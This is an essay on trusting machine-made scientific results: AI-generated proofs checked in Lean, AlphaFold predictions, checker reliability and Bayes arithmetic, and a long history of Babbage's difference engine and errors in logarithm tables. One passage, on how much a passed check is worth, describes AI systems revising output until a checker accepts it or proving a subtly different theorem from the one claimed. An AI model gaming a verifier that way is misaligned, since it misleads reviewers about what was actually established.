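# Trust in automated scientific results that reviewers cannot easily recheck

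## What it means to trust a result nobody rechecks

Scientists rely on far more results than they can check themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians, who cannot personally verify everything that new work builds on, rely on authors they know and journals they trust. This practice rested on the assumption that someone competent could recheck the work if necessary. Machines now produce proofs, data analyses and laboratory findings for which that assumption fails. A reader can decide whether to believe such a result based on its generating mechanism, meaning the process that produced it (an engine, a program, a trained model or a laboratory robot, with its inputs), or on independent verification, meaning a check that does not rely on that process being sound.

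People relied on results they could not easily recheck long before there were computers. Until electronic calculators became cheap, navigators, astronomers, engineers and insurers looked up logarithms, sines and annuity values in printed tables. The tables spared users the arithmetic, but no user could recompute them in full. Charles Babbage designed his calculating engine to produce such tables.

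Many of the results now in dispute come from language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by producing one likely piece of text after another. This process doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Proof assistants work very differently. In Lean, the best known, a person or an AI system writes a proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, describes AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as excessively literal.

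### Four obstacles to rechecking

A reviewer may find a machine's result too long, expensive, opaque or poorly documented to recheck.

The most obvious obstacle to rechecking a result is its length. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic posted in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and even a compressed version has some 76,000. Any single line of such a proof may be clear, but there are too many for reviewers to recheck easily.

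Even a short result can take a lot of work to check. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced 200 million structures, and confirming one takes laboratory work. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that predictions vastly outnumber the experiments anyone can run. The missing experiments matter because a prediction can be partly wrong. In an analysis of 74 receptor structures that Mo cites, AlphaFold 3 got the overall architecture right but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to the receptor.

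Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot follow or inspect its relevant steps. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, using code and other tools. It may work for days and make thousands of small decisions. A reviewer can ask it why it dropped an experiment, but as Mo notes, the answer may not reflect what happened inside the model.

Poor documentation is the most avoidable of the four. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the makers of 24 automated research systems had released. The code was public for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the step-by-step logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer can often start the same program without being able to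 repeat the run behind the published claim.

The obstacles to rechecking a result call for different remedies. A computer can read work that is too long for a person, provided the steps are explicit. Faster reading doesn't help with a prediction that takes a month of lab work to test. Opacity may not matter if someone can test the output separately from the method that produced it. When the record is missing, someone usually has to redo the study.

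### Right, believable, understood

Whether a result is right, whether a reader has reason to believe it, and whether anyone understands it are separate questions. People often confuse them when arguing about machine-made results.

A result may well be right even though outsiders have little reason to believe it. In October 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying modern physics, rests on firm foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists examined it. The proof is right or wrong regardless of that review, but people outside the committee have only OpenAI's word and record to go on.

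People can also understand the reasoning behind a result and still be wrong about it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the example of Leonhard Euler's formula, which states that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. Euler's contemporaries could follow his reasoning. But a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to work out exactly which solids the formula covers.

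Proof assistants have made it possible to believe a proof without understanding it. When people could check a proof only by following it, they learned why the result was true as they became convinced of it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, the number theorist Frank Calegari says of the Riemann proof that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Belief and understanding can also separate in empirical science. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that scientists may use an opaque model's outputs as evidence about a phenomenon if the model predicts it accurately across the cases on which they have validated it. They still have no account of the causes at work.

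DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979, when they wrote with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and absorbing it. In their view, a machine proof that nobody can read does not function as a proof, and a machine check conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified. Their argument is persuasive about what mathematicians want from proofs, since nobody can reuse a technique from an argument they cannot read, but it is less persuasive about belief. One trustworthy bit is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds, so the question is what makes that bit trustworthy.

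### Trust in the mechanism, trust in the check

One answer is that people can trust everything a process produces if the process itself is sound. They test a thermometer thoroughly once, then trust every later reading without rechecking it, including readings they could not have obtained any other way. Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields truths.

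This mechanism view does not require anyone to see inside the process, as the validated opaque model shows, but some researchers want to look anyway. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) maps the reasoning traces of AI agents as graphs of operations and searches them for untested hypotheses, ignored evidence and unresolved contradictions. If an agent reached a right answer while ignoring the evidence, that answer is a poor reason to trust its next one.

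Validation supports trust only in the kinds of case that somebody tested, and the interesting results tend to lie outside them. Mo also mentions that some companies change their models without notice, so the model that produces a result may not be the one that passed the tests. AI agents also lack the safeguards that lead scientists to accept the equally opaque reasoning of human colleagues. According to Mo, scientists accept it because colleagues have reputations to lose, can face sanctions and can respond to probing questions.

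The opposing answer is that only a check independent of the mechanism that produced a result can justify trusting it, so the result's origin is irrelevant. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists accepted it because of the evidence that followed. In computing, an untrusted program usually searches for an answer and a small trusted program tests it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) state in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error in the search program can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) draws the same conclusion about proofs by language models, where readers need to trust the checker and can disregard the model's reasoning.

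*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any proof. The human asks whether the proof checker Lean accepted the proof and whether the statement proved is the intended one. For laboratories, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) recommends testing high-consequence actions against measurements that the AI agent does not control, because an agent can reason soundly from a mistaken picture of the world. Relying on such checks requires that a suitable one exist, and medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

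Relying on a checking program also creates a regress, because someone has to trust the program too. DeMillo and Lipton argue that to believe a Lean proof, one must trust the language model that found it, the translation into code, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They draw on Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program proves little if the tools used to inspect and compile it are suspect.

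The worry has some basis. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, states that a proof is only as trustworthy as the implementation of the kernel that checks it, and that bugs that let Lean certify a false statement are rare but do occur. Lean (2026) announced in July that one had been fixed. In another case, a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer. DeMillo and Lipton attribute the double failure to shared blind spots. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* instead attributes it to two unrelated bugs and a proof constructed in a way that happened to trigger both.

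A checked proof still deserves more trust than an unchecked one. The language model should not be on DeMillo and Lipton's list, provided that it cannot tamper with the checker, because a working checker would reject a flawed argument from the model. People must still trust the kernel, a small program that many people have examined and several have rewritten in other programming languages. But the regress shows that the check view includes part of the mechanism view. People trust the kernel because of its simple design and its record, the same grounds that a defender of sound mechanisms would offer. The two camps disagree about which mechanism people must trust.

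### How much a passed check is worth

A short formula shows how the two sources of trust combine. Let *b* be the share of the mechanism's results that are right. Let *s* be the share of right results that the check accepts, and *f* its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that it lets through. Then the probability that an accepted result is right is

P(right | accepted) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

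The numerator counts results that are right and pass, and the denominator counts everything that passes. This is Bayes' theorem. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same expression for any combination of a fallible problem-solver and a fallible verifier.

Suppose a check accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones (*s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.1). If a good mechanism, with *b* = 0.9, sends it 1,000 results, 855 of the 900 right ones and 10 of the 100 wrong ones pass, so the probability that an accepted result is right is 855/865, or about 99%. If a poor mechanism, with *b* = 0.1, sends 1,000 results to the same check, 95 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones pass, and the probability falls to 95/185, or about 51%.

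The same effect misleads people about detectors of AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human work. If 100 essays in 10,000 are AI-written, only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written, but a different mix of human and AI-written essays can raise that figure to 95%.

Varying the false-acceptance rate shows when the mechanism matters:

| Check | Good mechanism (*b* = 0.9) | Poor mechanism (*b* = 0.1) |
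|---|---|---|
| None, everything accepted (*s* = *f* = 1) | 90% | 10% |
| *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.1 | 98.8% | 51.4% |
| *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.01 | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.001 | 99.99% | 99.1% |
| *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0 | 100% | 100% |

With no check, the formula reduces to *b*, the mechanism's reliability, so the mechanism view is correct at that end of the table. As *f* approaches zero, the term containing the wrong results vanishes and *b* stops mattering, as long as the mechanism is right at least sometimes. The check view is therefore correct at the other end.

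"Small" here means small compared with *b*. If only one result in a thousand is right, a result that passes a check with *f* = 0.001 has about a 49% chance of being right. Results from AI systems that try thousands of flawed arguments for every good one therefore need a far stricter check than a careful human author's do.

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations. Until mathematicians had worked through the others, readers were in the situation the no-check row describes, with little besides a guess at *b* to judge those results by.

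In practice *f* is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what is being checked as well as on the check itself. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied reviewers who can check only a few claims in a long document. They assembled documents from claims already labelled true or false, put two unsupported claims into each bad one, and drew five claims at random for checking, regardless of the document's length. A bad document of 10 claims passed 22% of the time, and one of 80 claims passed 88% of the time. If half of all documents were sound, a document that passed had an 82% chance of being sound at 10 claims and a 53% chance at 80.

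Aksu's derivation also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of how the result was produced. A system that keeps revising its output until the check passes breaks that assumption, because it is searching for anything the check will accept. For a reader who takes a proof assistant's acceptance as support for a paper's claim, *f* has to include more than the kernel's own errors. It also has to include cases where an AI system proves a slightly different theorem from the one in the paper. The kernel correctly accepts such a proof, but the proof doesn't establish the paper's claim.

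## Babbage, Lardner and the case for machine-made tables

In the 1820s and 1830s Charles Babbage and his supporters argued that a machine could make mathematical tables more accurate than any that people had made. Their case is an early and unusually detailed argument for trusting results because of the mechanism behind them. Babbage set out much of it in July 1822 in an open letter to Sir Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society. His son reprinted the letter in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889). The science lecturer Dionysius Lardner made the same case at much greater length in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), published in the Edinburgh Review.

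Babbage had a small working model of his Difference Engine by the summer of 1822, and in 1823 he began building a full-size version for the British government. The historian Doron Swade writes in *Automatic Computation* that the project collapsed in 1833 with about one-seventh of the calculating section complete. When Lardner wrote, nobody had made a table with the full engine, so his claims about its accuracy rested almost entirely on its design.

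### Where errors entered hand-made tables

Making a table by hand took several steps, and people made mistakes at every one. ("Computer" then meant a person who did calculations for a living.)

| Step | How errors arose | How the engine was meant to prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computers added wrongly, above all when carrying | Wheels add and carry |
| Copying | Someone wrote out the results for the printer | The wheels that hold a result also print it |
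| Typesetting | Compositors picked up the wrong piece of type | The engine selects the figures itself |
| Proofreading | Readers missed errors, and corrections added new ones | There are no proofs to correct |
| Printing | Type came loose, and pressmen put it back wrongly | The engine stamps each figure into a metal plate |

To show how bad the problem was, Lardner took forty tables at random from a private library of 140 volumes, which Swade thinks was quite possibly Babbage's own. He counted more than 3,700 errors that the publishers had acknowledged in printed errata. He argued that for each of these, many more must have gone unnoticed.

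This count is weaker evidence than it looks. Lardner doesn't say how many entries the tables contained, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Readers with the errata list can also correct the errors on it. Swade adds that Lardner seems to have ignored how tables improved over decades of use, as users reported mistakes and publishers fixed them.

Lardner's better evidence comes from tables that somebody rechecked. Someone recomputed a single page of a multiplication table published by the Board of Longitude, the British body concerned with navigation, and found about forty errors. A comparison of Taylor's *Logarithms* (1792) with an independently computed French manuscript revealed nineteen errors in Taylor. Lardner traced eighteen of them to carrying. A person adding a column has to remember the carried figure while working out the next one, and the people computing Taylor's tables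 forgot carries about as often as they made carries they shouldn't have. One forgotten carry, in the sine of 25°5′4″, spoiled that entry and the five after it, because each entry depended on the one before. The nineteenth error was a 9 turned upside down into a 6, probably at the press.

Correcting the errors created new ones. The Nautical Almanac, the official handbook of astronomical predictions for sailors, printed a list of corrections to Taylor in its 1832 edition. The list gave one angle as 4°18′3″ instead of 14°18′3″. The 1833 edition changed this to 14°18′2″, which was also wrong.

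Babbage had tried to produce a clean table by hand. Before publishing his own logarithms, he had the proofs repeatedly compared, number by number, with several earlier tables. Lardner reports that readers found 32 errors in the last reading before the printer cast the metal plates, and eight more in later readings. If all eight were already there, the readers before casting missed eight of the 40 known errors, a false-acceptance rate of 20%. The true rate may well have been higher, since later readers probably missed some too.

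### What Babbage claimed and what Lardner claimed

In the Davy letter, Babbage wrote that if the machine sets its own type, "all error in copying as well as in printing is removed". He then named two remaining sources of error. A person might put the wrong type in one of the machine's boxes, or type might fall out of a finished page. He had a test for the first and claimed to have made the second impossible. He also described a way to check for errors if anyone still suspected one.

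Lardner's language is more absolute. He wrote that the engine's printing would "preclude the possibility of error in any individual printed copy", and that only mechanical production could make errors like those in the Nautical Almanac impossible. Babbage used similar words in 1855, when he told the French Academy of Sciences that a Swedish engine transferred its results to a lead plate "sans possibilité d'erreur" (without possibility of error). But he was claiming only that the finished figures were transferred without error, not that the figures themselves were right.

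Swade cautions against reading Lardner's article as a statement of Babbage's views. Babbage wrote five papers about his engine between June and December 1822, and four of them explore what it could do for mathematics. For example, it could solve an equation by working through one value after another until the result reached zero. He wrote the fifth, the letter to Davy, partly to win support for a full-size machine. Lardner's article grew out of lectures he gave in northern English cities in early 1834. The institutions that hosted him thought the subject too hard for a popular audience, so he played down the mathematics and emphasized the scandal of faulty tables. Because Babbage supplied most of the technical material, historians have tended to assume that he also chose the emphasis.

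Errors still mattered to Babbage. Swade accepts that the project began in 1821, when Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of calculations and the discrepancies made Babbage wish that steam had done the work. The strength of the argument about errors also does not depend on who emphasised it. But it would be unfair to hold Babbage to Lardner's claim of infallibility, since Babbage's own letter included a check in case the machine went wrong.

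### Making a table by addition

The engine could be simple enough to trust because it only had to add. In his *Note on the Application of Machinery* (1822), Babbage told the Astronomical Society that his small engine had repeatedly made a table from the formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which produces many prime numbers. The table begins like this:

| *x* | Value | First difference (to the next value) | Second difference |
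|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between a value and the next one. Each second difference is the gap between neighbouring first differences, and here it is always 2. This is because subtracting the formula at *x* from the formula at *x* + 1 leaves 2*x* + 2, which grows by 2 whenever *x* grows by 1.

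The method of differences runs this in reverse. An operator sets the machine to a first value of 41, a first difference of 2 and a second difference of 2. The machine adds the first difference to the value, which gives 43, and the second difference to the first difference, which gives 4. Repeating the two additions gives 47 and 6, then 53 and 8. No one has to square or multiply anything. In one trial that Babbage described to Davy, the small engine produced thirty values of this table in two and a half minutes.

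The same approach works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of *x* with fixed coefficients. If the highest power is *n*, the *n*th difference is constant, and a machine needs *n* + 1 starting numbers. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but over a short enough stretch a suitable polynomial matches them to as many decimal places as the table shows. A table-maker could therefore cover a long table with a series of polynomials, resetting the machine for each.

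### From the wheels to the printed page

In the engine Lardner describes, each number occupies a column of wheels marked 0 to 9, with one wheel for each digit. The full design has seven columns of eighteen wheels, enough for a value and six orders of difference. Turning the main axis adds each column into its neighbour. To add a 4, the machine moves the neighbouring wheel forward four figures.

The machine carries in a separate movement. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it trips a trigger that releases a spring-loaded claw attached to the next wheel. During the next quarter-turn of the axis, a finger pushes the claw forward and moves that wheel on by one. Lardner compares the released claw to a memorandum. It stores the carry until it is needed, a job at which Taylor's computers failed. The fingers act one after another from the units upwards, so if a carry pushes a 9 round to 0, the resulting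 carry goes through in the same quarter-turn.

Wear or a knock could also leave a wheel between two figures. Lardner describes a second set of parts that pushes a slightly displaced wheel back into position and locks the whole machine if the displacement is larger. He concludes that the machine "will either calculate rightly, or not at all". Swade explains how the idea worked in Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed in the late 1840s and the Science Museum in London completed in 2002. At set points in each cycle, a wedge enters between the teeth of every figure wheel and straightens any wheel that is slightly out of place. If a wheel is out by more than 2¼ degrees, the wedge hits a tooth and the engine jams.

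Lardner's conclusion goes too far, because the locks test only whether each wheel is standing at a figure, not whether it is the right figure. If a claw failed to drop when it should, the next wheel would end up exactly one figure behind, the wedge would slide in cleanly, and the engine would continue with a wrong number. The locks would therefore not catch a missed carry, which is also the typical human mistake in Taylor's tables.

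Babbage changed the printing mechanism between the two texts. In 1822 he planned for the machine to take type from ten boxes, one for each figure, holding about 30,000 pieces in total. Someone still had to fill the boxes and might put a 2 among the 7s, so he had devised a test that would find any misplaced piece in less than half an hour. The engine in Lardner's article uses steel punches instead of loose type. A curved piece of metal on each result wheel raises a lever to one of ten heights, depending on the figure showing. The lever brings the matching punch into position, and the machine drives it into a copper plate, which printers could use as a mould for as many printing plates as they wanted. Nobody had to fill boxes with type, so the test was no longer needed.

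### Finding faults in a finished table

The method of differences also lets readers check a table. Two faults in the table of *x*² + *x* + 41 show how. In one, the machine correctly calculates 53 but the page shows 54. In the other, the first-difference wheels slip forward by 1 just after the machine has produced 47, so it adds 7 instead of 6.

| *x* | Correct table | One misprint | Slip in the first difference |
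|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 61 | 61 | 63 |
| 5 | 71 | 71 | 74 |

To find the misprint, a reader subtracts neighbouring values twice. The second differences should all be 2, but they come out as 2, 3, 0, 3. The misprint has changed the last three by +1, −2 and +1, and this pattern identifies the wrong entry. The reader needs only subtraction, and doesn't have to know how the machine works or even which formula it used.

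The slip is harder to spot this way because only one of the second differences (2, 3, 2, 2) is out of line. A reader who started checking at 47 would see a perfectly regular table. But the error grows from 1 to 2 to 3 as the table continues, so checking the last value against the formula reveals it. Putting *x* = 5 into the formula gives 25 + 5 + 41 = 71, while the table has 74.

Babbage proposed this check in the Davy letter. He wrote that if the operator has put the proper numbers into the engine, and the last number on a page agrees with one calculated beforehand, "the whole page must be correct". If the two disagreed, he would run the page again. Lardner recommended the same check for any stretch of the table in which the engine had run without interruption or adjustment by hand, because an error in one number would affect all the later ones by an increasing amount.

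His reasoning is nearly right. If the slip were in the column of values itself, 53 would become 54, and the next two values would be 62 and 72. Each would be too high by 1, so the error would persist without growing, and checking the last value would still reveal it.

Babbage's conclusion that the whole page must be correct has two exceptions, though. The misprinted table still ends in the correct value, 71, because the misprint did not affect the calculation. Two slips can also cancel each other. If the value column slipped forward by 1 at 53 and back by 1 at 71, the page would read 54, 62, 71, and two wrong values would pass. The second differences would reveal both kinds of error, so a careful reader would use both checks.

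Subtraction works less well on tables of rounded numbers. Rounding can move each value by up to half a unit in the last printed place, and so can move a second difference by up to two units. In a table of logarithms, a misprint of one unit in the last place could therefore be mistaken for the effect of rounding. Navigators would rarely have cared about an error that small, but a table could look regular and still contain one.

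The last-value check is useful because it takes little work. Someone calculates the last number on a page by hand and, if it matches, can accept the whole page, leaving aside printing faults and errors that cancel out. The check also counts as independent verification in the sense used here, provided the person works from the original formula and doesn't repeat the machine's additions. The best-known early argument for trusting a mechanism therefore included a check that would work even if the mechanism were faulty.

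### The figures that people put in

Babbage recalled in his memoirs that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him whether the right answers would come out if he put wrong figures into the machine. He wrote that he could not understand what confusion of ideas could lead anyone to ask. The answer is obviously no, but the question matters to anyone using a table, because they see only the figures that came out, not the ones that went in.

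Suppose the operator of the small engine sets the opening first difference to 3 when it should be 2. The engine then produces 41, 44, 49, 56, 65, 76. Every addition is right, nothing causes the locks to jam, and the second differences are all 2, because this is a correct table of *x*² + 2*x* + 41. Checking the differences will therefore never reveal the mistake, but checking the last value will, as long as someone has worked out 71 from the intended formula. The last-value check would also fail if someone chose the wrong formula and used it for both the starting numbers and the check.

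Lardner acknowledges that people had to set the machine. For each new table, an operator would turn the last column of wheels by hand to the constant difference. If a table's highest difference was only roughly constant, the operator would have to change it from time to time, and a bell would ring when a change was due. The bell did not check whether the new number was right.

Babbage's estimate of the labour his engine would save shows how much its tables depended on these inputs. His example was a huge set of tables that Gaspard de Prony had organised for the French government after the Revolution. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators used them to work out starting numbers, usually at intervals of 200 entries. Between sixty and eighty people who knew little more than basic arithmetic then filled in the rest by adding and subtracting. Babbage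 thought his engine could replace this last group and the copyists, cutting the workforce from 96 to 12.

The remaining twelve people would choose formulas, calculate starting numbers and supervise the machine. They would make fewer errors than 96 people, but each error could spoil more of the table. Because the machine's additions would take almost no human work, Babbage suggested making the intervals between starting numbers three or four times as long. A wrong starting number could spoil up to 200 entries in Prony's scheme, and up to 600 or 800 with the longer intervals. Prony's skilled calculators had also checked the finished additions against numbers they had calculated independently. With longer intervals, these checks would be less frequent.

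A long run of correct values doesn't show what the machine will do next. Lardner reports that the engine had produced a table of squares that was right up to the hundred-and-first term and then followed a different rule, because its makers had set it up to do so. Someone who had only the first hundred squares could not have predicted the change without knowing the setting. Babbage later based an argument about miracles on such behaviour in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*.

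### The Scheutz engine and Farr's life tables

Babbage never finished a full-size engine, so the first practical test of the idea came from Sweden. The Stockholm publisher Georg Scheutz read Lardner's article and set out to build a difference engine with his son Edvard. Merzbach (1977) describes in *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* how a government grant and Swedish supporters made it possible. Babbage praised the machine generously in 1855, saying that it used the same mathematical principle as his own but entirely different mechanisms for adding and carrying.

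A Royal Society committee that included the physicist George Stokes examined the Scheutz engine that year. In its report, reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines*, the committee calculated how long the machine could run, with every part working perfectly, before its results went wrong. The engine held numbers to fifteen digits, printed eight of them, and used four orders of difference. Errors would build up because the polynomial would gradually drift away from the true function and because the machine left out the digits beyond the fifteenth.

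The effect of the missing digits is easy to estimate. A starting fourth difference can be wrong by up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ simply because it stops at fifteen digits. After *n* steps, repeated addition has multiplied that error by about *n*⁴/24. The eighth printed digit becomes unreliable when the total reaches 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the limit comes where

(*n*⁴/24) × 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁹

This gives *n* of about 124, and the committee's slightly more precise formula gives 126. For a table of sines at every minute of arc, the polynomial's drift would have allowed about 196 steps, so the missing digits set the limit. The committee concluded that the operator could run the machine for about 100 values before setting it again. With entries five minutes of arc apart, the drift would become the tighter limit and allow only about 36 steps.

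An operator who ignored these limits would get wrong sines even from a machine that worked perfectly. No lock could prevent this, because each addition would be correct. The committee's members had to calculate on paper when to stop.

They also noticed that the engine's parts moved loosely and stayed in place by weight and friction. This made it simple and cheap, but also "exceedingly easy" to disturb on purpose. According to Swade, Babbage boasted that his own engine could not be deranged even by someone interfering with it while it was running. The Scheutz engine therefore tested the method of differences and automatic printing much more directly than it tested Babbage's protections against mechanical error.

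In 1857 the Scheutz engine produced a volume of specimen tables in London. *William Farr Publishes the First Instances of a Printing Calculator* calls them the first mathematical tables that a machine had both calculated and typeset. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought the engine that year and used it for experimental tables of Mars. After giving up on Babbage's engine, the British government paid for another Scheutz machine. *Having Refused to Support Babbage, the British Government Pays* records that the medical statistician William Farr first used it in 1859.

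Farr worked for the General Register Office, which kept the records of births, marriages and deaths. He wanted the machine for life tables, which show how many people in a starting group will still be alive at each age. Insurers use them to price annuities and life policies. In *On the Construction of Life-Tables* (1859), Farr put one of the series he needed into a form that the machine could calculate and print. His much larger *English Life Table* followed in 1864, with an appendix about the machine's part in the work. The Science Museum Group's *Tables of lifetimes, annuities, and premiums* gives the book's length as 605 pages.

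A bibliography of medical history calls the *English life table* the first extensive use of a mechanical computer in medical statistics. But it adds that the machine needed constant attention, and that the office soon went back to calculating by hand with logarithms. The office did not change to mechanical methods until 1911. In 1855, the Royal Society's committee had thought the earlier engine unlikely to get out of order if its users took reasonable care.

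This history counts against the idea that people could set the machine going and then trust it. It doesn't show that Farr's figures were wrong, because a machine that needs constant attention may still print correct tables. But if somebody has to watch the engine, reset it and correct it, the accuracy of the table depends partly on that person's skill. Lardner had claimed that his last-value check covered only stretches without adjustment by hand, and those stretches would get shorter as an attendant stepped in more often.

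Babbage's argument is strongest where he could name a kind of mistake and point to the part of the machine that prevented it. Copying errors, for example, could not occur where no one had to copy the figures. Other people could examine such claims because he had put the whole design on paper. Lardner says that the drawings covered more than a thousand square feet, and that Babbage had invented a notation for tracing every movement back to its source. From these, a critic can work out, without seeing the engine run, which faults its locks would miss.

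That kind of argument can justify trust in the additions and the printing, provided that the builders followed the design. The starting numbers and the choice of polynomial needed a separate check, because they came from people and the argument does not cover them. Table-makers usually had two people do such calculations independently and then compared the answers.

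## Computing twice, and errors that both computations share

The oldest form of independent verification is to have two people do the same calculation separately and compare their answers. Late in 1820, the Astronomical Society of London commissioned a set of star tables because the Royal Observatory's official ones were full of errors. According to Roberts, in *History of Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1*, two human computers worked out each page independently, and members of the Society checked the results. Babbage and Herschel were checking them in 1821 when Babbage wished that the calculations could be done by steam.

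Computing twice doubles the labour, and when the two results disagree, someone has to work the entry a third time to find out which result is wrong. Babbage had two people calculate most of the tables for his 1826 book on life assurance, and then lost both copies together. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, quotes him as saying that he had them all recalculated, some of them twice over again.

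### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each computer gets an entry wrong with probability *p*. When both get it wrong, they write down the same wrong figure with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that an error goes undetected is

*p* × *p* × *a* = *p*²*a*

With *p* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.1, this is one in 100,000. Ten per cent can be a reasonable value for *a*, even though a ten-digit number can be wrong in billions of ways, because people make some mistakes far more often than others. For example, two people who forget the same carry will get the same wrong figure.

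Now suppose that both computers work from the same sheet of starting numbers, and that the sheet leads both to the same wrong entry with probability *c* = 0.001. The probability of an undetected error rises about a hundredfold, to roughly *c* + *p*²*a*, or 0.00101. The share of the first computer's wrong entries that pass the comparison rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

Better or more numerous computers hardly help with such an error. The table gives the expected number of wrong entries that pass in a table of 100,000:

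| Arrangement | No shared source of error | Shared source, *c* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, *p* = 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Two computers, *p* = 0.01 | 1 | 101 |
| Two more careful computers, *p* = 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Three computers who must all agree, *p* = 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 |

Someone who believed the computers were independent would expect at most one error in any of the last three rows. Comparing their results would not correct that belief, because both computers would agree on every entry the sheet had spoiled.

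### The six errors in the logarithm tables

Most people who wanted to test a table compared it with one by another author instead of paying for a second calculation. Lardner describes their reasoning that people computing independently were very unlikely to make exactly the same errors. Babbage found that this check could fail badly when he prepared his own logarithms. His friend Thomas Colby needed about 250 sets of accurate seven-figure tables for the survey of Ireland, and Babbage compared the existing editions, from Adriaan Vlacq's of 1628 to Charles Hutton's of 1822. He reported the result to the Astronomical Society in March 1827 in a three-page paper, *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*.

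The same six wrong logarithms turned up in one edition after another. Roegel (2012), in *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, lists them with the correct values. These are the decimals, and what happens to them when a table-maker shortens them to seven places:

| Number | Vlacq | Correct | Seven places, from Vlacq | Seven places, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24626 | .3913939751 | .3913938751 | .3913940 | .3913939 |
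| 38962 | .5906413420 | .5906412420 | .5906413 | .5906412 |
| 57628 | .7606335875 | .7606335475 | .7606336 | .7606335 |
| 57629 | .7606410436 | .7606410836 | .7606410 | .7606411 |
| 63747 | .8044597412 | .8044597512 | .8044597 | .8044598 |
| 67951 | .8321958424 | .8321958524 | .8321958 | .8321959 |

The third and fourth rows show how at least two of the errors probably arose. Vlacq's table has an 8 where there should be a 4, and on the next line a 4 where there should be an 8. This would happen if two pieces of type had fallen out and a printer had put each back in the other's place. Swade mentions in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that Babbage made similar deductions from clusters of errors common to different editions.

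According to Lardner, thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 had all six errors, as did two from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Only Georg Vega's tables and the more recent printings of François Callet's were free of them.

The arithmetic of double computation explains why Babbage could be so sure that the table-makers had copied. With the figures above, the chance that a second, independent computer repeats one particular error is *pa*, or one in a thousand. The chance of repeating six particular errors is that figure to the sixth power, or one in a billion billion. Correct entries don't show whether a table was copied, since independent tables would agree on them too. People could therefore compare tables for two centuries, find that they agreed almost everywhere, and not realize that they came from one calculation.

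Babbage tried the same test on a table in Chinese characters that he found in the Royal Society's library. It had no title page and acknowledged no source, but it contained all six errors, and he called the conclusion that it came from Vlacq "irresistible". Roegel adds that Babbage could have learned this without any comparison, since Vega had mentioned the Peking edition in 1794. He also warns that Vlacq took some errors, including a misprint in the logarithm of 80, from Henry Briggs, who had calculated part of the logarithms before him. A shared error therefore proves that two tables have a common source, but it may not identify which table someone copied.

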